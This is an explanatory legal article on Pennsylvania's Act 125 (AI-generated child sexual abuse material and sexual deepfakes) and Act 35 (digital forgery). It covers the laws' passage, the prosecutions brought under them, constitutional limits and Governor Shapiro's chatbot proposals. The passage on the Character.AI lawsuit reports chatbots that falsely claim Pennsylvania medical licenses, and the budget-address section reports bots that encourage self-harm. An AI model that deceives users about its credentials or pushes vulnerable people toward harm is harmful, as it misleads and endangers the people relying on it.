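# Josh Shapiro and Pennsylvania's laws on AI deepfakes and AI-generated child sexual abuse material

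## How the two laws were made and how Shapiro argued for them

Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro has signed two criminal laws on the misuse of generative AI, software that learns patterns in existing images, recordings or text and produces new material resembling them. Both laws concern deepfakes, which are images, videos or audio recordings made or altered by computer so that they falsely appear to show a person's looks, speech or conduct. Act 125 of 2024 applies to realistic fake sexual images of children and of adults who did not consent. Act 35 of 2025 created the offense of digital forgery, the use of a person's faked likeness or voice to defraud or injure someone.

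Shapiro, a Democrat, became governor in 2023 after six years as state attorney general, Pennsylvania's chief law enforcement officer. A Pennsylvania governor can ask legislators for a bill, often in the annual budget address, but cannot introduce one. Once both chambers pass a bill, the governor can sign it, veto it or do nothing, in which case it normally becomes law after 10 days. Throughout Shapiro's term, Democrats have controlled the state House and Republicans the state Senate, so both laws needed votes from both parties.

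In July 2024 Shapiro let Senate Bill 187, which is closely related to Act 125, become law without his signature. The bill replaced the term "child pornography" with "child sexual abuse material" (CSAM) in a law on internet access in schools and public libraries. CSAM is material depicting a person under 18 in a sexual act as the statute defines it. The bill's sponsor preferred the term because it identifies the child as a victim of abuse. The bill relied on the Crimes Code, the state's main criminal statute, to define CSAM, but the code did not yet do so. Central Bucks News reported in *‘Child sexual abuse material’ bill becomes law with Shapiro’s support* that a companion bill to add the definition was still waiting for a Senate vote. Shapiro supported Senate Bill 187's aim but said the missing definition was a "technical defect" that kept him from signing. Act 125 added a definition of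 CSAM to the Crimes Code that October.

Pennsylvania sorts crimes into grades, and the grade sets the maximum sentence. Felonies are the most serious, followed by misdemeanors and then summary offenses. The maximums below come from *Fiscal Note, Senate Bill No. 1213*, which the Pennsylvania House Appropriations Committee's staff wrote for the bill that became Act 125. Act 35 uses two of the same grades.

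| Grade | Maximum prison term | Maximum fine | Where the two laws use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary offense | 90 days | $300 | Minors who send sexually explicit images, real or fake (lowest grade) |
| Misdemeanor, third degree | 1 year | $2,000 | The same offense (middle grade) |
| Misdemeanor, second degree | 2 years | $5,000 | The same offense (highest grade); sharing a fake sexual image of an adult to harass, annoy or alarm |
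| Misdemeanor, first degree | 5 years | $10,000 | Sharing such an image of a minor; digital forgery |
| Felony, third degree | 7 years | $15,000 | AI-generated CSAM (lowest grade); digital forgery in a scheme to defraud, coerce or steal |
| Felony, second degree | 10 years | $25,000 | AI-generated CSAM |
| Felony, first degree | 20 years | $25,000 | AI-generated CSAM, where a sentencing enhancement applies |

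### Act 125, from bill to law

Senator Tracy Pennycuick, a Republican who chairs the Senate Communications and Technology Committee, introduced Senate Bill 1213 on May 29, 2024, with two Democrats, Jimmy Dillon and Lisa Boscola. State law already prohibited distributing intimate images without consent. In *Protecting Our Children*, Pennycuick (2024) argued that the existing law did not clearly address images made with AI and that Congress had not yet fully dealt with the problem.

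The sponsors complained that, in cases involving children, prosecutors might be unable to bring charges unless the image showed a real child. They pointed to Lancaster County, where police had opened an investigation in August into fake nude photos that used the faces of more than 20 teenage girls. The Pennsylvania Senate Republicans' *Legislation to Combat AI-Generated Deepfake Images of Minors in PA* cites the district attorney's view that charges were not possible in some cases because the images did not involve actual children.

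The gap may have been narrower than that. Pennycuick later told FOX43, a local television station, that the old law was a "grey area" on creating such material with AI. The station also reported that prosecutors had charged two boys with possessing and disseminating AI-generated images of classmates at Lancaster Country Day School, but not with creating them.

The Senate passed the bill unanimously on June 10, and the House amended it in October. According to the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Pennsylvania 2023 SB1213 Amended*, the Senate's text had extended the existing offense of sexual abuse of children to "any artificially generated depiction." The House replaced that phrase with "artificially generated child sexual abuse material," which it defined. It also added an exception for AI developers who promptly report such material once they know of it, and replaced "child pornography"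 with the new term elsewhere in the state's criminal and prison statutes.

The House committee's budget analyst could not estimate how many people would be convicted under the wider offenses and therefore gave no total cost. Each additional state prisoner cost about $16,100 a year.

On October 9, the Senate accepted the House's changes by 49 votes to 0 (Pennsylvania Senate Democrats, 2024). Ryan Mackenzie, a Republican who had sponsored a companion bill in the House, called final passage unanimous (Pennsylvania House Republicans, *Mackenzie Applauds Passage of Bill to Combat AI-Generated Deepfake Pornographic Images*, 2024). In the Senate debate, Boscola emphasized how realistic and permanent the images are, and Dillon cited a New Jersey case with victims as young as 14 (TribLIVE, *Pa. legislators approve bill outlawing sharing of deepfake porn*). The new offenses could not apply to conduct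 from before the law, so they did not cover images that people had already circulated.

Shapiro signed the bill on October 29, 2024, and it took effect 60 days later, on December 28. The law firm Orrick lists the same effective date in its tracker of state AI laws.

### Act 35 and the case for it

Pennycuick announced a second bill in a memo to colleagues in February 2025 and introduced it on April 29 as Senate Bill 649. BillTrack50's *PA SB649* (2025) lists twelve sponsors, seven Republicans and five Democrats, including John Kane. The Senate passed the bill on June 10 with no dissenting votes, and the House passed it on June 26 with very few, as Eisenstadt (2025) reported in *Creating deepfakes with malicious intent will soon be a crime in Pennsylvania*. Shapiro signed it on July 7. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Act 35* (2025) again set a 60-day delay, making the law effective on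 September 5, 2025.

In the Pennsylvania Senate Republicans' *Pennycuick Bill Targeting Rise of Deepfake Scams Signed into Law* (2025), Pennycuick named a broad range of harms: criminals imitating relatives to swindle the elderly, fabricated political videos and calls that mislead voters, and malicious content about celebrities and private citizens. She also stressed that the law left room for parody and satire. Free speech was already a concern in the state capital, where a 2021 bill against deepfakes in political advertising had drawn objections.

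Shapiro's argument for the digital forgery law was mostly about money. He began his statement in the Pennsylvania Governor's Office's *Governor Shapiro Signs New Digital Forgery Law, Protecting Pennsylvanians from AI Scams* by claiming that Pennsylvania was leading on AI and benefiting economically from it. He also promised to protect residents and hold accountable anyone who used AI "to defraud or exploit Pennsylvanians." His office gave the example of a scammer who fakes a grandchild's voice to get an older person to send money, and the announcement did not mention elections.

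The release supported this with figures from the state's Department of Aging, which received nearly 18,500 reports of financial exploitation in fiscal year 2023–24. That was almost a third of all its abuse reports, and the number of financial exploitation cases had nearly doubled since 2017. The figures are evidence that older Pennsylvanians are frequent targets of financial abuse, but they cover exploitation of every kind, and the release gave no separate number for deepfakes or cloned voices. The rise also began well before voice cloning was cheap and common. The case for Act 35 therefore rested less on measured AI fraud than on the plausible expectation that AI would make an existing kind of fraud easier.

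Shapiro also presented the law as part of a wider consumer protection program. In May 2025 he had opened a single state hotline and website for complaints about scams, insurance and loans, which his office described as a response to weakening federal protections. The release advised families to agree on code words to guard against cloned voices.

No separate statement by Shapiro on Act 125 has turned up, though one may exist. The July 2025 release mentions Act 125 in a single sentence, which says that Act 35 builds on it. The public arguments for Act 125 therefore come mainly from its legislative sponsors, while Shapiro argued for Act 35 in his own words.

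### From punishing users to asking for duties on companies

Both laws set criminal penalties for people who circulate or keep fakes, and largely spare the companies that make the tools. Act 35 exempts technology developers outright, and Act 125 exempts AI developers who promptly report what they find. Shapiro began asking for something different in February 2026, in *Governor Shapiro’s 2026-27 Budget Address as Prepared for Delivery*. He welcomed data centers and spoke of a contest with China for "AI supremacy," then turned to companion bots, which are chatbots that hold personal conversations. He said that 30 percent of teenagers use an AI chatbot every day, that lonely children may find a bot easier to approach than a parent or teacher, and that some bots encourage vulnerable people to harm themselves.

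He made four requests of the legislature:

- Require age verification and parental consent.
- Require companies to detect when a child mentions self-harm or violence against others, and to direct the child to the appropriate authorities at once.
- Require companies to remind users periodically that no human being is on the other side of the screen.
- Prohibit chatbots from producing sexually explicit or violent content featuring children.

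The last request comes closest to Act 125. Prosecutors can already charge a person who knowingly possesses or distributes AI-generated CSAM. A ban on a chatbot's output would put the duty on the company that runs the chatbot, before any user has shared anything. Shapiro did not say in the address what penalty a company would face or who would enforce the rule.

Shapiro called the field "entirely unregulated," but argued in the same passage that bots claiming to hold Pennsylvania medical licenses were already breaking the law. He told several state agencies and his lawyers to look for ways to act against the developers without waiting for a new law.

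At the first of two roundtables that followed, held later that month in Carnegie, near Pittsburgh, Shapiro announced a package of advice for parents, teachers and older people. He also announced a 12-member task force at the Department of State, which licenses professionals, to take complaints about bots that practice a profession without a license. His administration would share complaints with Attorney General Dave Sunday, a Republican. The Pennsylvania Governor's Office's *Governor Shapiro Takes Action to Protect Pennsylvanians Using AI* explains that this division of labor follows existing law, under which the Department of State polices unlicensed practice and the attorney general investigates unfair and deceptive trade.

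Sunday joined Shapiro for the second roundtable, in West Chester in March. By then the state had received nearly a dozen complaints, and the task force was reviewing about 10 cases. The discussion also returned to the kind of harm that led to Act 125. A parent from Radnor High School, where five ninth-grade girls had been victims of what the governor's office called "predatory AI," said neither the police nor the school had known how to respond (Pennsylvania Governor's Office, *Governor Shapiro Holds Roundtable Discussion with Attorney General Sunday on Protecting Pennsylvanians*). She asked for a protocol schools could follow, which none of Shapiro's four requests would have provided.

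On May 1, 2026, the state sued Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, in Commonwealth Court, which hears cases involving the state government. An investigator for the Department of State had opened an account, searched for "psychiatry" and found many characters, the Associated Press reported in Fortune (2026). The investigator then started talking to "Emilie," a character the service described as a doctor, according to Spotlight PA (2026). One chatbot claimed to have a Pennsylvania license and gave an invalid license number, according to *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI*, from the Pennsylvania Governor's Office.

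The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) invokes the Medical Practice Act rather than either of the two deepfake laws. The act bars anyone without a license from practicing medicine or offering to. The case is civil, and the state can seek a court order to stop the conduct without showing that it injured any particular person. The governor's office called the suit the first enforcement action of its kind announced by any governor. No ruling has surfaced as of December 2026.

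In June, after the suit was filed, a Spotlight PA reporter still found chatbots on five websites that claimed, when prompted, to hold Pennsylvania medical licenses (White, 2026, *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI*). A lawsuit binds only the company sued, which is a practical argument for the general rules Shapiro wanted.

The House took up part of that agenda in the fall. On September 28 it voted 133 to 70 for a chatbot safety bill by Representative Melissa Shusterman, a Democrat, with 30 Republicans joining all 103 Democrats. The bill would require companies that operate companion chatbots to provide disclosures and safeguards. The attorney general would enforce it, with fines of up to $100,000 per violation per day. Jason Ortitay, the senior Republican on the House technology committee, called the bill "an important start" but objected that companies covered by it would have to know each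 user's age. They would therefore collect more information about everyone and keep a record of which users are children, as the Williamsport Sun-Gazette reported in *House passes kids’ chatbot safety bill but gets pushback on invasiveness* (2026). The same objection applies to Shapiro's first request, since a company cannot verify ages without gathering evidence of them.

It then went to the Senate, and there is no known report of a vote there. *Bipartisan bills set to fail as PA legislature wraps its session* (Caruso, Huangpu and White, 2026) reports that legislators were finishing their two-year session by October 22 and that several bipartisan bills were still stalled. Bills that have not passed both chambers expire with the session. There is no sign that any of Shapiro's four requests had become law by early December 2026.

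The legislature did pass two narrower AI measures that October. One would make advertisers disclose AI-generated material that misleads consumers about what they are buying, as MediaPost reported in *Pennsylvania Passes Bill Requiring Disclosure Of Misleading AI In Ads* (2026). It is unclear whether Shapiro signed it. He signed the other, House Bill 2474, in late October. It requires mandated reporters, people such as teachers who must by law report suspected child abuse, to tell the state's child abuse hotline about any CSAM they learn of, including material that was AI-generated or produced by a minor. The Department of Human Services must then pass the reports to law enforcement, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Pennsylvania law expands protections against AI abuse, hazing* (2026). The law gives schools part of the procedure the Radnor parent had asked for in March.

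## The 2024 law on AI-generated sexual images and its use in court

Act 125 added fake images to three existing sections of the Crimes Code rather than creating a single new deepfake offense: section 6312, on sexual abuse of children; section 3131, on intimate images of people of any age; and section 6321, on minors who send sexually explicit images. Only section 6312 carries felony penalties.

### What the act prohibits

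The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Act 125* (2024) defines artificially generated CSAM as material that appears to authentically depict a child under 18 in a prohibited sexual act, or a simulation of one, that never happened. Its production must also have depended substantially on technical means, such as AI or photo editing software, rather than on someone physically impersonating the child. The definition would therefore exclude an obvious cartoon or a film in which an adult actor plays a teenager. The prohibited acts include nudity if it is shown for a viewer's sexual stimulation, so a fake nude photo of a child can qualify.

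Section 6312 makes it a crime to knowingly distribute, show, possess or control such material, to possess it for distribution, or to intentionally view it. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the child in the image exists.

The act did not change the section's grading rules. Under the earlier text, in the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *§ 6312. Sexual abuse of children*, a first offense of distribution, possession or viewing is a third-degree felony, and a later offense is a second-degree felony. A first offense is also a second-degree felony if the image shows indecent contact with the child, or if the child is under 10 or prepubescent. The House fiscal note also listed first-degree felonies for AI-generated CSAM, but under the section's wording only the separate offense of making CSAM, in subsection (b), can be a first-degree felony.

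The exception for AI developers covers anyone who designs, codes or produces an AI system and makes it commercially available, even free of charge. Developers who learn of artificially generated CSAM are exempt if they report it as soon as reasonably possible to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the national clearinghouse for such reports. The act does not require them to look for the material and sets no separate penalty for failing to report it. A developer who does not report the material loses the exemption, but a prosecutor would still have to prove that the developer knowingly possessed or distributed it.

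The rules on images of adults are much narrower. Section 3131 used to cover only people who shared real intimate images of a current or former partner to harass, annoy or alarm that partner. Act 125 made it an offense to share an artificially generated sexual depiction with intent to harass, annoy or alarm someone. The term means a realistic fake image of a person nude or in sexual conduct. The new offense covers images of people of any age and is one grade higher if the image depicts a minor. The offense for real images still covers only partners, so a stranger who posts a real nude image to humiliate someone does not violate section 3131, even though posting a fake one would.

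Act 125 does not make it a crime to create a fake nude of an adult and keep it private, or to share one without the required intent, perhaps purely to amuse strangers.

### Whether earlier law left a gap

Officials have credited the act with making AI cases possible, but the Lancaster County case shows that their claims are too broad. Sunday said the act allowed felony charges "in AI cases that we previously could not prosecute" (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *AG Sunday's Child Predator Unit Files its First A.I.-Involved Child Sexual Abuse*, 2025). Lehigh County's district attorney, Gavin Holihan, said the use of AI to create CSAM had gone unpunished before the act (Hope, *Bethlehem man becomes first sentenced under new law*, 2025).

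In 2023 and 2024, two boys in Lancaster County used an AI application to make girls they knew appear nude. The Lancaster County District Attorney's Office counted 60 victims, 59 of them minors, and 347 images and videos. Forty-eight of the victims attended Lancaster Country Day School, and the boys took most of the original photos from the girls' social media profiles. The boys continued until May 2024, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Lancaster County teens who created AI nude images of classmates*. Act 125 took effect seven months later, so its new offenses could not apply.

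In March 2026 both boys, by then 16, nevertheless admitted in juvenile court to 59 felony counts of manufacturing CSAM, along with conspiracy and a misdemeanor obscenity offense. The judge gave each of them six months of probation and 60 hours of community service, and ordered $12,000 in restitution for the victims' counseling, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *2 Teens in Lancaster Co. Juvenile Court Ordered to Serve Probation*. The judge said adults would probably have gone to state prison. The boys can have the case expunged after two years if they stay out of legal trouble, according to Scolforo's (2026) report from the hearing, *Two private school boys get probation for using AI*.

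The manufacturing counts match section 6312(b), which Act 125 did not amend. The Joint State Government Commission's *Report of the Task Force on Child Pornography* (2022) describes that subsection as the manufacturing offense. The subsection applies to anyone who knowingly photographs, films or "depicts on computer" a child engaging in a prohibited sexual act or a simulation of one. The old bans on distribution and possession also covered any "computer depiction" of a child in a real or simulated act.

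The district attorney's original charges also included 59 counts of sexual abuse of children, separate from the counts for dissemination and possession. FOX43's report that prosecutors had not charged the boys with creating the images therefore appears mistaken.

Prosecutors could therefore win felony findings for some AI images without the new law. But because the boys admitted the charges, the court did not have to decide how far the old wording extends. Heidi Freese, a lawyer for one of them, said there were interesting legal issues that would be decided "on a different day in a different case." A future defendant could argue that a child whose face someone pasted onto another body never engaged in any act, real or simulated. The defendant could also argue that subsection (b) does not cover artificially generated material, because in 2024 legislators named such material in the bans on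 distribution and possession but not in that subsection.

The Lancaster pictures were morphed images, which combine a real child's picture with a virtual or adult body shown nude or in sexual activity. A wholly synthetic image shows a child who does not exist. The old law's wording, "a child under the age of 18 years," fits such images poorly, so it probably did not cover them. Act 125 covers sharing, possessing and viewing them, but not making them. Prosecutors can bring a possession charge against someone who generates and saves a wholly synthetic image, but a first possession offense is one grade below manufacturing.

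### The First Amendment problem

Whether an image shows a real child also affects how well a charge survives a constitutional challenge. Under the main Supreme Court precedents, the outcome depends largely on whether the material is obscene and whether making it harmed a real child. These precedents appear in a federal appeals ruling of August 2026, reproduced in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026).

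Material is obscene if it appeals to a prurient interest in sex by community standards, depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. The First Amendment generally does not protect obscene material, but *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) held that states may not punish people merely for possessing it at home. *New York v. Ferber* (1982) allowed states to ban the distribution of CSAM made with real children even when it is not obscene, because the images record abuse and the market for them encourages more. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) allowed states to ban possession of such material at home as well.

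Congress went further in 1996 and banned sexual images that only appear to show a minor. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down the ban because it covered images that were not obscene and were made without harming a child. The Court rejected the government's arguments that such images could help abusers seduce children, encourage pedophiles, sustain the market for real abuse images and make prosecutions harder by casting doubt on which images were real. It did not rule on morphed images, which a separate provision covered, but said that they "implicate the interests of real children" and are closer to the material in *Ferber*.

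Act 125 has the same two weaknesses as the 1996 ban, since it requires neither an identifiable child nor obscenity. It is narrower because it excludes adult actors and unrealistic drawings. Those exclusions protect some of the films and artworks that a broad ban might catch, but the act still covers photorealistic images of nonexistent children, which are made without a victim. Section 6312 exempts material used for genuine educational, scientific, governmental or judicial purposes but does not list art or literature.

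After the government lost in court in 2002, Congress passed a law that covers only obscene images but applies whether or not the minor shown exists. The *Anderegg* case tests that law. Prosecutors in Wisconsin allege that Steven Anderegg, a software engineer, used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make hundreds of sexual images of children and sent some to a minor on Instagram. They charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images and with transferring them to a minor. The government conceded that none of the images in the charges showed a real child.

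On August 25, 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of the possession charge. It held that *Stanley* protected Anderegg's possession of the images at home and that the Supreme Court had already rejected the government's reasons for an exception. The other three charges remain. Two of the three judges wrote separately that courts would benefit from new Supreme Court guidance, now that AI images can be almost impossible to tell from photographs.

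The ruling does not bind Pennsylvania's courts, but the Supreme Court decisions it relies on do. The table shows the legal status of each kind of image under those decisions.

| Kind of image | Sharing it | Keeping it at home |
|---|---|---|
| Record of a real child's abuse | States may punish it (*Ferber*) | States may punish it (*Osborne*) |
| Morphed image of a real child | Open, but probably closer to *Ferber* | Open |
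| Wholly synthetic and obscene | States may punish it as obscenity | Protected, according to the Seventh Circuit |
| Wholly synthetic and not obscene | Protected (*Free Speech Coalition*) | Protected (*Free Speech Coalition*) |

Act 125 can apply to everything in the bottom three rows if the image looks authentic. Pennsylvania's best reply is that morphed images injure real children. At the Lancaster hearing, victims described anxiety attacks, trouble concentrating on schoolwork and fear that the pictures would resurface. Federal prosecutors have also brought cases over such images. Most recently, a Bucks County man pleaded guilty to making fakes with four real children's faces (Thrasher, 2026, *Bucks County man pleads guilty to using AI*).

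For wholly synthetic images, the state could prosecute only people who share obscene ones. This would be safer because Pennsylvania already has an obscenity law, but it would give up much of what Act 125 added.

The state could also argue that the technology has changed too much for the 2002 decision to stand. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote at the time that the government might have a compelling interest in regulating some lawful images if it could no longer prove which ones showed real children. The Court also left room for stronger evidence that virtual images lead to abuse. But the Seventh Circuit surveyed the research and found it inconclusive, and only the Supreme Court can overrule its precedent. No Pennsylvania appellate decision on Act 125's constitutionality had surfaced as of early December 2026.

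### Charges and convictions

The attorney general's office announced its first charges under the act on April 14, 2025. Agents had found 29 files of alleged AI-generated CSAM on a York County man's phone, and the office charged him with 33 felony counts of possession, which also covered non-AI images. The office was still investigating how the files were made. Prosecutors do not need to know this to charge possession, so the charge is useful when a suspect may have downloaded the material.

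A county prosecutor won the first conviction. A Bethlehem man had taken photos of children from a parent's social media account, used AI software to make the children appear nude and saved three altered images. He pleaded guilty in September 2025 to one count of possession and later received a sentence of 28 months to 10 years, as Hope reported. The 10-year maximum is too long for a third-degree felony, so the count was presumably second-degree. The images were morphed, like those in Lancaster, and the old law's ban on computer depictions might have covered them too. Because he pleaded guilty, the case did not test the act's constitutionality.

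By late November 2025, the attorney general's office had charged six people under the new provisions, according to MyChesCo's *AI Twist in Abuse Material Cases*. That count excludes cases brought only by county prosecutors, such as the one in Lehigh County.

Minors have faced lighter charges since the act took effect. In the Council Rock district in Bucks County, authorities charged two juveniles in 2025 with unlawful dissemination of sexually explicit material by a minor. In the Radnor case, authorities charged one juvenile with harassment in January 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported.

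Act 125 may be part of the explanation. It extended section 6321, the lesser offense for minors, to artificially generated depictions, and section 6312 exempts most conduct that section 6321 prohibits. For some minors, the act may therefore have replaced a possible felony with a misdemeanor or summary offense. The Lancaster boys acted before that change.

The case of state police corporal Stephen Kamnik shows how little the act applies to deepfakes of adults that are kept private. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pa. State Police corporal pleads guilty* (2026), investigators found about 3,000 deepfakes in which he had put women's faces on naked bodies, using photos from the state's driver's license database and police records. There is no report that he shared them.

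Kamnik pleaded guilty on April 8, 2026, to nine felonies and six misdemeanors, including unlawful use of a computer, unlawful duplication, illegal recording and sexual abuse of children, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Pa. State Police Cpl. Pleads Guilty to Using Work Computer* (2026). Section 3131 is not among the offenses listed there or the charges announced a year earlier in the office's *Pa. State Police Corporal Faces New Charges Regarding Secret Recordings* (2025). WPXI's *Pennsylvania state police corporal sentenced for sex crimes, including secretly recording coworkers* (2026) reported on November 2 that he received five to 10 years in prison, seven years of probation and lifetime registration as a sex offender.

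None of the listed offenses prohibits using AI to create pornography as such, although the station described Kamnik as convicted of that. The fakes of adults seem to have been relevant mainly to the computer and database charges. The count of sexual abuse of children, under section 6312, was for possessing CSAM. The attorney general's office said in 2025 that some of the AI material depicted children, but it did not specify in its announcements whether the count he admitted involved those files. The investigation began in November 2024, before Act 125 took effect, so the old version of section 6312 may have applied.

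### The duty to report

Act 125 also did not change the reporting rules that had allowed the Lancaster images to multiply. In November 2023, Lancaster Country Day School received an anonymous tip through Safe2Say, the state's school safety tip line, naming a student rumored to have AI-altered nude images of other students. The school told neither the police nor ChildLine, the state's child abuse hotline. It filed a ChildLine report on June 4, 2024, after receiving more information, but did not separately notify the police. The criminal investigation began after parents notified the police.

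District Attorney Heather Adams concluded that the school's staff had broken no law. The definition of child abuse exempted harm by one child to another, and the boys' alleged offenses were not on the list of crimes that mandated reporters must report even when a child commits them. She urged legislators to change the law. Mission Kids (2025), a child advocacy center, testified to the Senate in November 2025 that the child protection law posed another obstacle because it applied only when there was a real, identifiable victim.

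Downard (2025), in *Pa. bill closing ‘gap’ for AI-generated child sexual abuse materials*, reported that the Senate unanimously passed a bill on the subject that month. The bill's provisions became part of House Bill 2474, which Shapiro signed in October 2026. The sponsor, Representative Nikki Rivera, cited the Lancaster case and a 2025 case in Bucks County, apparently the one in Council Rock, in which two middle school students made explicit deepfakes of 12 girls. According to Pennsylvania House Democrats, nobody told the police in either case that the images were being shared, and more victims followed.

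O'Mara (2026) reported in *Pennsylvania passes anti-hazing law after Cheltenham High School football abuse case* that the new law passed unanimously. It also made hazing reportable as child abuse. According to WHP 580's *New Law Tightens Reporting Rules After AI Child Porn Cases* (2026), the law takes effect 90 days after signing, which means late January 2027.

The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *HB2474* (2026), as introduced in April, would require mandated reporters to make a report when they have "reasonable cause to suspect the existence" of CSAM or artificially generated CSAM. A teacher would not need to know who made an image or whether the child in it was real. Under that wording, the November 2023 tip would probably have required the school to call ChildLine about six months before the boys stopped making images.

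## The 2025 digital forgery law and what it leaves out

Act 35 added section 4101.1, on digital forgery, to the Crimes Code's chapter on forgery and fraud. Unlike Act 125, it is not limited to sexual images.

### What prosecutors must prove

The text that the Pennsylvania General Assembly enacted has three elements:

- The defendant intended to defraud or injure someone, or knowingly and intentionally helped another person to do so.
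- The defendant "generates or creates and distributes" a forged digital likeness as genuine.
- The defendant knew, or reasonably should have known, that the likeness was forged.

The state must show that the defendant both made and distributed the fake, but not that anyone believed it or lost money. Someone who maliciously forwards another person's deepfake therefore seems to fall outside the section unless the two worked together. The "should have known" standard also probably adds little, because people who make a fake nearly always know that it is one.

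A forged digital likeness is a computer-generated image of an actual, identifiable person, or a recording of such a person's voice, that meets four conditions:

- It closely resembles a genuine image or recording of the person.
- It misrepresents the person's appearance, speech or behavior so much that it changes its "fundamental character."
- It is likely to deceive a reasonable person.
- The person did not consent to it.

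Minor retouching would not meet the second condition. The definition also excludes a synthetic face of someone who does not exist, even if a romance scammer uses it, and a voice imitated by a human on the telephone.

Shapiro's office presented the law as a measure against AI, but the section never mentions artificial intelligence. Its term "computer-generated" also covers work done with ordinary editing software, so prosecutors do not have to prove which program a defendant used or whether it counts as AI.

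### Exceptions and the notice defense

The section does not apply to constitutionally protected activity, police officers performing their duties, providers and developers of the technology used to make a likeness, or online services. A separate clause protects security work, so a company could presumably test its employees with a clone of their manager's voice.

An earlier version of the bill exempted parodies that were a "matter of public interest or have political or newsworthy value," according to White (2025), *Pa. lawmakers advance AI regulations, despite proposed Congressional moratorium*. The enacted text mentions neither parody nor satire. The wording probably changed on June 9, 2025, when, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk, the Senate voted 47 to 3 to adopt an amendment by Pennycuick.

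The general phrase is broader because it also covers protected speech on private matters. But the Constitution would protect that speech anyway, and the phrase doesn't help a satirist work out which speech is protected. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Forged Faces, Real Liability* describes exceptions for satire and for content in the public interest. That description fits the earlier version better than the enacted one.

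The law's exemption for technology companies does not depend on reporting misuse, unlike Act 125's exemption for AI developers. A company stays exempt even if it knows that scammers are using its voice-cloning tool. Read literally, the exemption would even protect a scammer who wrote the cloning software, though a court would probably reject that reading.

The argument for sparing these companies is that a general-purpose tool has many lawful uses and the user chooses the unlawful one. Margaret Durkin of TechNet, a technology industry group, made a similar case about a House bill on election deepfakes, asking that liability be limited to whoever creates and disseminates the fake, according to White (2025), in *Pa. House unanimously passes bill to crack down on deepfakes*. But if the state spares these companies, it gives up leverage over the businesses best placed to prevent misuse, for instance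 by checking that a person has agreed to have their voice cloned.

Defendants can also avoid conviction if they took "reasonable action" to notify viewers or listeners that the likeness was not genuine. This is an affirmative defense, which the defendant must raise and support. The section does not specify the size, wording or duration of a label, so a court would have to decide whether a brief caption or a hashtag is enough.

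### Misdemeanor or felony

Digital forgery is normally a first-degree misdemeanor, punishable by up to five years in prison. It becomes a third-degree felony, punishable by up to seven years, if the defendant commits it as part of a "scheme to defraud, coerce or commit theft of monetary assets or property."

The governor's office overstated the reach of the felony charge. According to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Governor Shapiro Signs New Digital Forgery Law*, prosecutors can bring it against people who use AI-generated content "to commit fraud or cause injury," but a person who intends only to injure, without any scheme to defraud, coerce or steal, commits a misdemeanor. Insurance Journal's *Pennsylvania Digital Forgery Law Targets AI Scams and Financial Exploitation* (2025) repeated the error.

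Eisenstadt wrongly reported that digital impersonation is a misdemeanor and that fraudulent intent makes it a felony. Impersonation alone is not an offense under the section, and intent to defraud can already be part of the misdemeanor. The grade of the offense does not depend on the defendant's record, although some summaries tie the felony to repeat offenses.

The grading clause is also ambiguous. The words "of monetary assets or property" may describe only theft, or they may also limit "defraud" and "coerce." If they limit all three, a fraud that sought something other than money or property, such as a vote, would remain a misdemeanor. No court is known to have ruled on the question.

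### Three examples

A caller plays a grandmother a clone of her grandson's voice begging for bail money. This is digital forgery because the caller intends to defraud her, presents the voice as genuine and lacks the grandson's consent. Since the aim is money, the offense is a felony, even if she hangs up without paying. The most likely dispute is over the word "recording" in the digital forgery section, which does not address live audio. Software can now convert a caller's speech into another person's voice during a live call, so a defense lawyer could argue that nobody made a recording.

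An employee might fabricate audio of a supervisor using racist language and email it to the company's owner to get the supervisor fired. The digital forgery section does not define "injure," but the sponsors listed damage to reputations among the harms they had in mind, and losing a job is a concrete injury. This would be a misdemeanor, although the governor's office's description of the law would make it a felony. If the employee instead threatened to release the audio unless the supervisor resigned, the scheme to coerce could raise the grade of the offense.

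Suppose a comedian posts a realistic video of a mayor singing about potholes that displays the word "parody" throughout. The comedian has not presented it as genuine, a reasonable viewer would probably not be deceived, and there is no evident intent to defraud or injure. A prosecution would fail because the elements of the offense are not met, so the comedian would not need the notice defense or the exception for protected activity.

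Some political images need no label. In October 2025 Stacy Garrity, the state treasurer and later the Republican candidate for governor, posted a fake image of Shapiro holding a to-do list with the budget unfinished. WPSU (2025) said the image was cartoonish and hard to mistake for the real governor.

### The Garrity ad and election deepfakes

A year later, Garrity's campaign released a more realistic ad in which an AI-generated Shapiro talks about taxes, abortion and data centers. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) gives the fullest account of the ad. The fake governor says, "This ad was created with AI, thanks to big, beautiful data centers," then claims he fast-tracked data centers in Pennsylvania right after receiving $5 million in political contributions. Shapiro's spokesman, Manuel Bonder, called the ad cheap and dishonest.

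The ad meets part of the definition because it shows an identifiable person and attributes to him a confession he did not make. Shapiro evidently did not consent. But the spoken line makes it hard to argue that the campaign distributed the video as genuine, and it would also support the notice defense. A muted or shortened clip might fool a viewer, though the section uses a reasonable-person standard.

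Intent would be even harder to prove. The campaign wanted Shapiro to lose votes, and a prosecutor would have to persuade a court that losing votes is an injury. Criticism of an opponent is also central to what the First Amendment protects. The ad was therefore probably lawful under Act 35.

That explains an apparent contradiction. Pennycuick had named fabricated political videos among the reasons for the law and told a Senate committee that digital forgeries "even influence elections." Yet Roach (2026), in *Pa. law doesn't regulate AI-generated candidates in election ads*, reported a week before the election that state law did not regulate them. Act 35 has no rule about candidates, campaigns or voting, and it does not require campaigns to label deepfakes. It might apply to an extreme case, such as a candidate's cloned voice giving voters a false election date, if a court accepted that the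 caller meant to defraud or injure them. MediaPost reported that the AI advertising bill legislators passed in October 2026 concerns goods and services.

#### The House bill

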